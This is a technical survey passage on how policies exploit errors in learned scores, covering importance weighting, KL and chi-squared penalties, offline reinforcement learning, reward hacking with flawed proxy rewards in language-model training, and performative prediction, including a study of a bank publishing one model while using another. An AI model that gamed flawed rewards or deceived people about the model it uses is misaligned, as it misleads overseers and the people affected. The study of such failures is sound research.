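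The weights probably did not produce most of this gain. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, replacing the original reference with the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% after two. Ackermann and colleagues tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, and the win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% without a clear trend. They did not report a run with equal weights, so the remaining gain may come partly from replacing the reward model with a newly trained one, which may not share all the errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

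### Networks that fit every example

Weighting may also have little effect on a network that fits every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to classify photographs as cats or dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

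The usual loss function explains this. Let m be an example's *margin*, which measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. For a well-classified example, the loss is close to exp(−m), so a weight of w changes it to

w × exp(−m) = exp[−(m − log w)].

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. Once a network classifies every example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the one with the largest possible margin, regardless of how the examples are weighted.

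Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that weights of bounded size do not change this limit, but also show that training in practice may stop well before reaching it. Their bound on the remaining distance to the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. This fits Byrd and Lipton's results, in which a language model that usually trains for three or four passes needed more than 100 before the effect of the more extreme weights settled. Xu and colleagues also show that weights do affect the final result when a linear model cannot separate the classes, because reducing errors on some examples then increases errors on others.

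Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function rather than the size of the network when importance weighting fails. They replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that shrinks like 1/m, where m is the margin, so that a larger weight produces a larger margin even after very long training. This improved test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the usual loss with the same kind of weighting. In their theoretical example, however, the best weights were roughly the cubes of the probability ratios rather than the ratios themselves, so a class that was ten times too rare needed a weight of about 1,000.

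Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect of reweighting, and so does a strong penalty on large parameters. A weak penalty may not be enough. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove for a broad class of reweighting methods that very large models end up close to the same models trained without reweighting, even with a penalty, if it is too small to affect training accuracy much.

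The objection is therefore strongest for large classifiers trained for a long time with the usual loss. It applies less to the superconductor oracle, because Fannjiang and Listgarten stopped training it when the weighted loss on validation data stopped improving.

### Cases missing from the data

Reweighting cannot supply missing examples, even when the weights fully affect training. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models give every possible answer some probability, so the ratio between the two policies' probabilities always exists. But an answer's probability can be too small for it to appear in any realistic dataset.

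In the normal example with μ = 5, half of the policy's cases lie above 5. Only about one in 350 datasets of 10,000 examples contains even one such case, and that case would have a weight of at least 268,000. The weighted loss is correct on average only because these rare datasets offset the errors in all the others. The full weights should average 1, so an average far below 1 is a warning sign. In a typical dataset from this example, the average would be about 0.16.

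Flattening the weights can hide a lack of data. With α = 0.2, the effective sample size at μ = 5 rises to 3,679, the same as for full weights at μ = 1, but the dataset still almost certainly contains no case above 5. Half of the policy's cases lie above 5, and the model's predictions for them would still depend on how it extrapolates.

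## Can a separate model of the data keep the policy where the scores are reliable?

One can restrict where the new policy goes instead of correcting the scoring model everywhere the policy goes. A second model, fitted without the scores, describes either the data distribution or the policy that collected the data, and the new policy is penalised for departing from it. This can help even in low-density regions, because recognising that a region is nearly empty takes less information than learning what happens there. But the penalty applies to real improvements in those regions as well as false ones.

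### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability of option y under the data-collecting policy, s(y) the option's score, and π the new policy. A common objective is the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

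s(y) − β{log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1} + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp[s(y)/β] / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp[s(y)/β] over all options. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from this solution. That divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy does as well.

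An action with π₀(y) = 0 keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. A small positive probability gives much less protection, because the factor multiplying it grows exponentially with the score. Suppose every action's true value is 0, but a sparse action with π₀ = 0.01 is wrongly given a score of 3, while all other actions have a score of 0.

| Penalty strength (β) | Probability of the sparse action | Predicted average score |
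|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.41 |

The true average is 0 in every row, so the predicted gain is entirely false.

The penalty can also let a policy move beyond the range of the data. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network's score keeps rising by 1 per unit of x, as a plain ReLU network's can. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β is then a normal distribution with mean 1/β. At β = 0.2 the mean is 5, and a dataset of 10,000 examples would almost certainly contain no example that high.

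### Ways to build the limit

*Conditioning by adaptive sampling*, or CbAS, was one of the search methods in the superconductor experiments. It starts with a density model p₀ of known designs and a goal S, such as a critical temperature above some threshold. Its target is the distribution of ordinary designs that happen to meet the goal, which Bayes' rule gives as

p₀(x | S) = p₀(x) × P(S | x) / P(S).

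The oracle supplies P(S | x), the chance that design x meets the goal, and P(S) is the average of that chance over ordinary designs. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) explains that CbAS trains a search model to approximate this target because computing P(S) directly is usually infeasible. Few ordinary designs meet an ambitious goal, so CbAS samples from the current search model instead. It weights each design by P(S | x) times the ratio of its density under p₀ to its density under the search model.

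The target has the same form as the KL solution, with log P(S | x) as the score and β = 1. Because P(S | x) cannot exceed 1, a design's density can rise by at most a factor of 1/P(S). This limit is 100 if the oracle predicts that 1% of ordinary designs meet the goal, and a million if it predicts that one in a million do. A more ambitious goal therefore weakens the protection by raising the limit.

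*Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019) tests CbAS with an oracle that was trained on little data and kept rising where the true function fell to zero. The CbAS target put little density in that region. In Fannjiang and Listgarten's superconductor experiments, DbAS used the same weights as CbAS but without the density ratio. With a fixed oracle, CbAS had a smaller oracle error on its designs than DbAS, but its top designs had a lower median temperature.

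BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' method for learning from fixed data, uses a generator instead of an explicit density. The generator is a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling the data, here the recorded actions. In each situation, BCQ draws several actions from the generator, adjusts each within a small range and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The number of draws therefore affects how far the policy can move from the data. If the generator produces a particular overrated action 1% of the time, that action has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10 draws and about a 63% chance in 100.

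A third approach, called *pessimism*, lowers the scores of poorly covered actions. In the 100-action example, subtracting two standard errors from each score lowers the best well-covered score from 0.25 to about 0.05 and the best sparse score from 1.54 to −0.46. A sparse action then has the highest score less than a fifth of the time, instead of over 99% of the time. A well-covered action with a true value of 0.5 would still score about 0.3 and usually rank first.

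A neural network has no count of observations for each action, so it needs a substitute for the standard error. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and others introduced in 2020, lowers the value estimates of actions that the policy might choose and raises those of recorded actions. Other methods train several models and penalise actions for which the models' predictions differ.

### Penalties on simulated cases

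A world model lets a policy train on simulated experience, but the simulation can wander into regions that the records don't cover. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, add a density model to catch these cases. Their method, GORMPO, estimates the density p of each simulated action together with the state it leads to. If log p falls below a threshold τ, GORMPO reduces the predicted reward by

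λ × tanh(τ − log p).

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty is 0.76λ for a case one unit below the threshold and 0.995λ for a case three units below. Density models differ widely in the scale of their log-densities, and capping the penalty at λ keeps the penalties comparable.

Tumay and colleagues removed 22–27.5% of the records from datasets for three simulated robots, mostly from one unsafe region. They then added GORMPO to two existing methods, MBPO and MOBILE. MBPO trains on short simulated runs mixed with real records but does not directly penalise uncertain predictions, while MOBILE penalises disagreement between several world models. The table gives scores averaged over three runs, where about 100 is expert performance.

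| Robot | MBPO alone | MBPO with best density model | MOBILE alone | MOBILE with best density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 | 106.0 |
| Hopper | 4.8 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 113.0 |
| Walker2d | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 | 118.0 |

The density penalty helped substantially on HalfCheetah, but MBPO still failed on the other two robots, where small errors in predicting when an episode ends quickly make the simulation unreliable. MOBILE's large gain on Hopper may come from avoiding a single bad run, since its three runs varied widely without the density penalty and hardly at all with it. Picking the best of five density models also inflates the results, as one of the five lowered MOBILE's score on Walker2d from 116.0 to 49.2.

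The method guarantees that the policy's true return falls below its penalised predicted return by at most an amount that grows with the errors of the density model, the world model and the reward model. The proof assumes these errors are bounded for every state and action, including those with no data, which is a strong assumption in low-density regions.

### Why one generator cannot do both jobs

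A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) can keep a policy near the data without computing densities. A generator produces samples while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. If the generator trains only to make the discriminator misclassify its samples, it should end up reproducing the data distribution.

*Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that using the policy as the generator conflicts with training it to maximise value. Suppose 30% of the recorded actions in some situation are good and 70% are bad. To fool the discriminator, the policy must take bad actions 70% of the time, but to maximise value it should never take them. Vuong and colleagues prove that the best compromise is a reweighted version of the data, which neither matches the data nor fully maximises value.

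Their method, DASCO, trains a second generator to produce the rest of the data. The discriminator sees an equal mixture of the two generators' actions, so only the mixture has to match the data. If p is the data distribution, π the policy and a the second generator's distribution, then

½π + ½a = p, so a = 2p − π.

A probability can't be negative, so π can be at most 2p. In the example, the policy can take good actions 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, while the second generator takes only bad ones. The ideal policy keeps the better half of the data and leaves the other half to the second generator.

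This limit also bounds the effect of scoring errors. If no action is more than twice as likely under the policy as in the data, the average size of the error under the policy is at most twice the average in the data. The sparse action with the false score of 3 could get a probability of at most 2%, but the same cap would apply to an equally rare action that was really worth 3. Giving the policy a smaller share of the mixture would loosen the limit. With a 10% share, an action could become ten times as likely as in the data.

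The networks only approximate this ideal, so DASCO also reduces the influence of the value estimate when the discriminator rates an action as much less realistic than the recorded one. Vuong and colleagues tested the method mainly on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. They compared it with CQL and with IQL, another method for fixed data.

| Tasks (maximum total score) | CQL | IQL | DASCO |
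|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes with noisy or biased data (400) | 234.4 | 172.3 | 294.7 |
| Six standard mazes (600) | 414.0 | 431.3 | 506.1 |

On six walking and running tasks whose data contained many good runs, DASCO's total was only slightly higher than CQL's (534.9 against 523.5).

Removing the second generator lowered the score in all four tasks where Vuong and colleagues tried it, for example from 63.9 to 55.0 in a large maze with biased data. In that maze, the second generator never reached the goal when it controlled the robot by itself, so the two networks had specialised. Without the weighting of value estimates, scores in the two large standard mazes fell to zero, so DASCO's good results there depend on more than splitting the data between two generators.

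### Coverage and the χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty measures the wrong kind of distance. They measure how well the data cover a policy by the *coverage coefficient*

C = the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's own choices.

If the policy is the same as the old one, C = 1. C is also the average squared importance weight, so the effective sample size is about n/C. The *chi-squared (χ²) divergence* D is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the data. This means C = 1 + 2D, so penalizing D penalizes lost coverage.

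A short inequality connects coverage to scoring errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a general version, which implies that

average error under the policy ≤ √C × root-mean-square error on the data.

In the first example, the policy with an 80% chance of the sparse action has C ≈ 64.5. The score is wrong by 3 on 1% of the data, so the root-mean-square error is 0.3. The limit is therefore 8.03 × 0.3 = 2.41, which equals the false gain in the table.

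A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. Suppose the new policy gives an answer 5% of the time that the old policy gave once in a million times, and the relative probabilities of all other answers stay the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.5, but C is about 2,500, so the average error can be 50 times the root-mean-square error on the data.

With a χ² penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies

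π(y)/π₀(y) = [s(y) − c]/β, or zero if that is negative,

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio now rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. If scores span a range R, a KL penalty lets an option become up to exp(R/β) times as likely, and a χ² penalty up to 1 + R/β times. In the first example at β = 0.5, these limits are 403 and 7, and the sparse action gets 7% of the probability instead of 80%. In the normal example at β = 0.2, the policy's mean is 1.6 instead of 5, and only about seven cases in a million lie above 5.

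A larger β would make the KL policy cautious too, so comparing the penalties at the same β isn't enough. Huang and colleagues use an example with four actions to test whether a penalty can hold back rare actions while still letting the policy move towards well-covered ones. A safe action makes up half the data and has a reward of 0.5. Two rare actions make up 0.5% each in the version here, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth action is common and has a reward of 0. If the dataset happens to contain neither rare action, the scoring model may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. The best policies are then as follows.

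| β | KL: safe action | KL: overrated action | χ²: safe action | χ²: overrated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 2% | 75% | 1% |

The KL policy never puts much more than 83% on the safe action. A weaker penalty moves it to the overrated action, and a stronger penalty keeps it on the worthless action. The χ² policy does well over a wide range of penalty strengths. The KL policy's best result in this example improves as the rare actions become rarer, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no strength of KL penalty works.

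They also prove a guarantee for their own method. Let ε be the scoring model's root-mean-square error on the data, and compare the new policy with any other policy whose coverage coefficient is C. Apart from constants, the new policy falls short of it by at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The βC term is the loss from too strong a penalty, and ε²/β is the loss from too weak a one. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the best choice is β = 0.05, and each term equals 0.2. The policy is therefore nearly as good as any well-covered alternative, even if the data cover other policies badly. The constants can be large because they grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The guarantee also requires people's preferences to reflect an underlying reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same protection when preferences may be circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

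### The χ² penalty in language models

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, rearranges the KL solution so that β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] serves as the reward of answer y. Huang and colleagues changed one line of this method, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π₀. The resulting method, χPO, combines a χ² penalty with a KL penalty. The χ² penalty limits how far the policy moves from π₀, and the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the conversion between policies and rewards requires. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives a variant with the same two penalties for data with both ratings and comparisons.

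Huang and colleagues trained a summarization model with 1 billion parameters by both methods, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

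At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that its performance drops less when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long. It still lost more than 8 percentage points after four passes at β = 0.05, so it reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

### Keeping to familiar states

In a long task, a policy can stay close to the old one at every step and still reach unfamiliar states. If it makes an unusual choice 1% of the time, about 63% of its 100-step runs will include at least one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise differences between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits over time. They can't calculate these distributions directly, so they train a discriminator to estimate them.

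They tested both kinds of penalty in simulations where the designer's reward was a flawed stand-in for the true one. In the glucose task, for example, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the stand-in reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best penalty strength (higher is better).

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
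|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalising visited states as well as actions made a larger difference than replacing KL with χ². With a penalty on actions alone, the glucose policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, and the patients' glucose levels gradually left the healthy range. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. There, χ² did slightly better than KL (a reward of 16.94 against 16.81, up from 16.37 at the start).

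The stand-in rewards in these experiments were wrong by design, not because data were scarce. The mathematics nevertheless applies to low-density regions, because it assumes only that the two rewards have a correlation of r on the cases the original policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how bad the true reward could be under that assumption. Let g be the gain in the stand-in reward, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the original policy, and let X = C − 1. The true gain is then at least

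r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(X − g²).

With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2 if X = 2. If X = 5, the lower bound on the gain is −0.4, so the policy might be worse than the original. Liu and colleagues train a policy to maximise this worst case, and it achieved higher worst-case rewards than a policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The bound does not apply to a policy that visits cases the original never reaches, because a correlation measured on other cases does not limit the true reward there.

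### When the density model is wrong

The density model has to learn from the same data as the scoring model, so both may be wrong in the same sparse region. A high density also doesn't always mean that an input resembles the data. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and others found that density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles. If a case has 100 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every feature is zero, at about e⁵⁰ times its value at a typical data point. A rule that rejects only low densities would accept an input there, although almost no data points fall nearby.

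Nalisnick and others later proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the data, not just whether it is high enough. This test would reject the centre in this example, but an unfamiliar input can still have a typical likelihood by chance.

Tumay and colleagues compared five kinds of density model, using shifted copies of the data as unfamiliar cases. In the simulated robot tasks, a diffusion model gave nearly the same likelihoods to familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Kernel density estimation*, which adds up the influence of nearby data points, often ranked the cases correctly, but its threshold was so badly placed that its decisions were little better than chance. In a medical task that involved reducing patients' heart support, the penalties from the VAE and the diffusion model stayed at zero throughout training, and patients were less stable under the resulting policies.

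Better detection usually led to better policies in these experiments. On Hopper, however, the best detector barely improved MOBILE's score, while the diffusion model raised it to 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's low likelihoods pushed the penalty close to its maximum, which made the policy more cautious. A high policy score is therefore weak evidence that the density model is accurate.

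A density model can help even if it is often wrong, because a false improvement is accepted only when the density model and the scoring model are both wrong about it. If each wrongly accepts 1% of unfamiliar options and their errors are independent, both wrongly accept one in 10,000. But a search through a million unfamiliar options would still find about 100 that both wrongly accept, and the errors may not be independent when both models were trained on the same records.

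Language models avoid part of this problem because the starting model's probability for any answer is known exactly. That probability describes coverage only if the starting model also wrote the answers that people compared. If another model wrote those answers, an answer that is likely under the starting model may still be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### Mixed data and the space between modes

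Many methods describe the data-collecting policy with a single normal distribution, which can fail badly if the data come from several people or systems. Suppose half the recorded actions lie close to −1 and half close to +1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single normal distribution fitted to these actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Under this distribution, the action 0, which nobody took, is 1.6 times as likely as −1 or +1. A penalty based on this model would push the policy towards the gap between the two groups.

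*Behavior Estimation from Multi-Source Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) measured the effect using datasets of one million steps, each collected from between one and five trained agents. BRAC-v, which uses a KL penalty and models the data with a single normal distribution, lost about half its performance when the data came from five agents instead of one. Zhang and Kashima instead fitted a set of policies, assigned each recorded run to one of them and penalised departures from that policy. Their method performed consistently regardless of the number of agents. On a standard Hopper dataset that mixed expert and average behaviour, it scored 98.1 against BRAC-v's 0.8. However, they reported results for the number of policies that worked best on each dataset, and someone without access to test results could not have chosen that number so well.

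Something besides the normal model probably also makes mixed data difficult, because CQL, which doesn't model the data-collecting policy, got worse with more agents too. BCQ, whose VAE can represent several groups of actions, still performed well.

More flexible generators have their own errors. In *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) fitted several models to data with eight separate clusters. A VAE covered all eight but also put probability in the gaps between them, because its training objective heavily penalises a low probability for a recorded action but only lightly penalises extra probability elsewhere. A GAN limited to normal distributions missed some clusters. A GAN without that limit captured the clusters well, and Yang and colleagues built their method on it. To avoid false improvements, it is safer to miss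 a cluster, which makes the policy lose some good actions, than to fill a gap, which can lead it to take actions with no data behind them.

### The cost of staying near the data

If the sparse action in the first example were really worth its score of 3, always taking it would earn 3, while the cautious policy with β = 2 would earn only 0.13 on average. Pessimism can also reject good actions in the 100-action example. With two standard errors subtracted, a sparse action worth 1 would beat the best of the worthless well-covered actions only about 15% of the time.

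Simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues show that the improvement lost to a penalty can vary widely between tasks. Training with the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved 84% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. No penalty achieved more than 21% in the pandemic task. A good pandemic policy apparently had to behave very differently from the original one, and none of the penalties tested could distinguish that change from a harmful one.

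Huang and colleagues reply that nearly matching the best well-covered policy is about the best that fixed data allows. If the records contain nothing about an action, no method can tell a real improvement from a false one. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't settle how cautious to be. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softened form of best-of-n and finds that the best selection strength depends on the scoring error. Stronger selection, which moves further from the original policy, is better when the scores are accurate, but an intermediate strength is best when they aren't.

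It is hard to find that strength without trying the policies. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from the data, because it depends on the unknown true rewards and coverage. In the experiments, researchers could look at real results. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength by true reward, Vuong and colleagues selected policies by running them, and Tumay and colleagues allowed 100 test episodes for tuning. A hospital or lender with only old records would have to guess the strength, so its results would probably be worse than those in the experiments.

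A penalty can also hold back the exploration that would supply the missing data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) examines methods that collect new comparisons during training and add a bonus meant to encourage unfamiliar answers. It proves that, under a KL or χ² penalty, a common form of this bonus instead pulls the policy back to the original one.

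## Can the world's response be modelled separately from the predictor?

Keeping a policy close to familiar cases works if those cases keep having the same outcomes. Those outcomes may change when people react to the model, so a lender comparing new models needs to know how people would behave under each one.

A lender can fit a second model, a *response model*, to predict the distribution map D(θ) for undeployed predictors. The lender then picks the predictor with the lowest predicted performative risk, which is its expected loss on the population that deploying it would produce. If the whole population responds to the predictor's parameters, each deployment shows the distribution map at only one value of θ, so even a million records from three deployments show the response at only three values.

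### Plug-in optimization

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a general version of this approach:

1. Draw predictors at random from a wide range, deploy them and record the data that follow.
2. Choose a family of possible distribution maps, indexed by a parameter β, and find the β that best fits the records.
3. Use the fitted map to calculate each predictor's performative risk, and choose the predictor with the lowest.

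The third step needs only computing time, because the fitted map can simulate the population for any predictor.

Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with another biased coin. The predictor is a number θ, the forecast chance of heads, and the true chance is ½ + μθ + ηθ². The analyst doesn't know about the squared term and assumes ½ + βθ. If the deployed predictors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fitted β approaches μ + 0.75η as data accumulate.

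With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, β is 0.25 and the plug-in choice is θ = 0.75, which has an average squared error of 0.219. Ordinary retraining would settle at about θ = 0.65, with an error of 0.228. The best choice is θ = 1, with an error of 0.2. Using the wrong response model is better than ignoring the response, but it achieves only about a third of the possible improvement. That model's prediction at θ = 0.75 happens to be exactly right, so deploying the predictor would not reveal that a better one exists.

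*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) models the response using the costs people face when they change their behaviour, and shows which predictors to deploy to estimate that model efficiently. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) instead uses a method that refits a linear response model to all past deployments each time the predictor is updated.

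A response model also has to describe the predictor that people believe is in use. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) considers a bank that publishes one model and uses another to make decisions. The paper recasts the earlier coin example, with a feature of +1 or −1, as a loan problem. With μ = ε = 0.2, the lowest error the bank can achieve while using the model it publishes is 0.183. If it publishes θ = 1 but uses θ = 0.4, its error falls to 0.09. An institution that models people's response separately from the predictor can therefore use that knowledge to mislead them, as well as to predict what they will do.

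### Misspecification and estimation error

Lin and Zrnic divide the plug-in method's error into two parts. Let M be the largest gap, over all predictors, between the true performative risk and the risk that the response model would predict with unlimited data. Let S be the largest gap between that prediction and the one from the data actually collected. Then

excess risk of the chosen predictor ≤ 2(M + S).

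No prediction is wrong by more than M + S. The chosen predictor can be worse than predicted by up to that much, and the best predictor can be better by up to the same amount, so the gap between them is at most 2(M + S). In the coin example with unlimited data, S is 0 and M is 0.05, so the bound is 0.1. The actual gap is 0.019.

The misspecification error M does not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose the response model describes 95% of people correctly and the other 5% behave arbitrarily. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Lin and Zrnic's bound allows an excess risk of up to 0.2 from misspecification alone.

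The plug-in method's estimation error S shrinks roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of parameters in the response model and n is the number of observations, each from a separately drawn predictor. Lin and Zrnic compare this with a method that assumes no response model, whose guaranteed error shrinks as n to the power −1/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters in the predictor. With d = 10, halving the error takes about four times as much data for the plug-in method and 2,048 times as much for the method without a response model. In their simulations, the plug-in method's excess risk quickly fell towards zero when the response model was correct and levelled off above zero when it was wrong.

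A confidence interval may cover only the estimation error. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) constructs intervals for the plug-in method, and in simulations its 95% intervals had the right coverage no matter how misspecified the linear response model was. Such an interval shows how far the response model's answer might move with more data, but not how far that answer is from the true optimum.

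### Flexible response models and few deployments

Lin and Zrnic suggest using a more expressive response model, such as a neural network, when the analyst knows little about the response and has plenty of data. A more expressive model reduces M but can greatly increase S if the deployed predictors were all similar.

Suppose the coin is fair whatever the prediction. The best predictor is θ = 0.5, with an error of 0.25, and the worst are 0 and 1, with an error of 0.5. The analyst doesn't know this, so they deploy three predictors, observe 1,000 flips under each and fit a curve to the frequency of heads.

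| Predictors deployed | Response model | Standard error of the predicted chance of heads at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Straight line | 6 percentage points |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Quadratic curve | 47 percentage points |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Straight line | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Quadratic curve | 1.6 percentage points |

With the three similar predictors, about 60% of the time the quadratic curve wrongly predicts that θ = 0 or θ = 1 would beat θ = 0.5. It predicts a favourable population for a predictor that nobody has tried, and deploying that predictor would double the error. Held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the curve passes exactly through the three observed frequencies and new flips under the same predictors would closely agree with it. The same false improvement appears in the 100-action example, but here the low-density region is in the space of predictors.

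Fitting a straight line would almost never lead to this mistake, but the fit would be wrong if the true response were curved. Spreading out the deployments makes the quadratic curve safe to use, but it requires deploying two very poor predictors.

When a model has many parameters, a few deployments may not show how people respond to most of them. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) simulates a credit model with nine features and a linear response. The analyst observes the population under a baseline model and two others, each of which changes the weight on a different feature. These deployments show how people respond to those two weights but not to the other seven, no matter how many borrowers are sampled. The standard estimate sets the unknown responses to zero, as if nobody would manipulate those seven features.

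*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that if an analyst knows the response's parameters only to within certain ranges, data from the original distribution can't remove an error that grows with the total width of those ranges.

### The overlap problem

A single deployment gives different predictions to different people, so if each person responds only to their own prediction, it might be possible to estimate the effect of predictions from the records of that one deployment. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study this idea by training a model to predict a person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. They then use the model to estimate outcomes under a new predictor.

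Most predictors give the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the data can't be used to separate the prediction's effect from the effect of the features. In causal inference, this is called a lack of *overlap*.

Suppose an applicant's default risk would be x if predictions had no effect, and let p be the predicted risk. The old model predicted exactly x, and each percentage point of p adds half a point to the true risk through a higher interest rate. An applicant with x = 20% therefore has a 30% chance of default under the old model. Three formulas fit all the old records perfectly. A new model predicts 10% for this applicant.

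| Formula for default risk | Under the old prediction (20%) | Under the new prediction (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (predictions have no effect) | 30% | 30% |
| x + 0.5p (the truth) | 30% | 25% |
| 1.5p (only predictions matter) | 30% | 15% |

No amount of data from the old model can show which formula is right. A lender who used the third formula would expect lower predictions to halve defaults, but defaults would actually fall by only a sixth.

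Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found this error in an experiment with census income data and simulated responses. When the old predictor was a linear function of the features, a linear model that took the recorded predictions as an input learned a formula like the third. Under a new predictor, this model did worse than one that ignored the predictions. The experiment used 200,000 records, so a small sample was not the cause.

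### Conditions that separate the effects

Adding random noise to predictions is the most direct remedy, because similar people then receive different predictions. For this to work, the old predictor must have had some chance of giving each person the prediction the new one would give. A small amount of noise was enough in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' experiments, but the models were linear, so an effect measured over a narrow range of predictions applied everywhere. With a flexible model, predictions far from the old ones would still be in a low-density region. Randomization also means giving some borrowers arbitrary interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending regulations are an obstacle to this.

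Without randomization, the prediction's effect on outcomes may still be identifiable if the old predictor was more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the direct effect of income on default is linear, but the old prediction also included the square of income. Any curvature in the outcomes must then come from the prediction, so its size can be used to estimate the prediction's effect. This works only if the new model's flexibility is limited, because a model that can also fit a curved direct effect of income cannot separate that effect from the prediction's.

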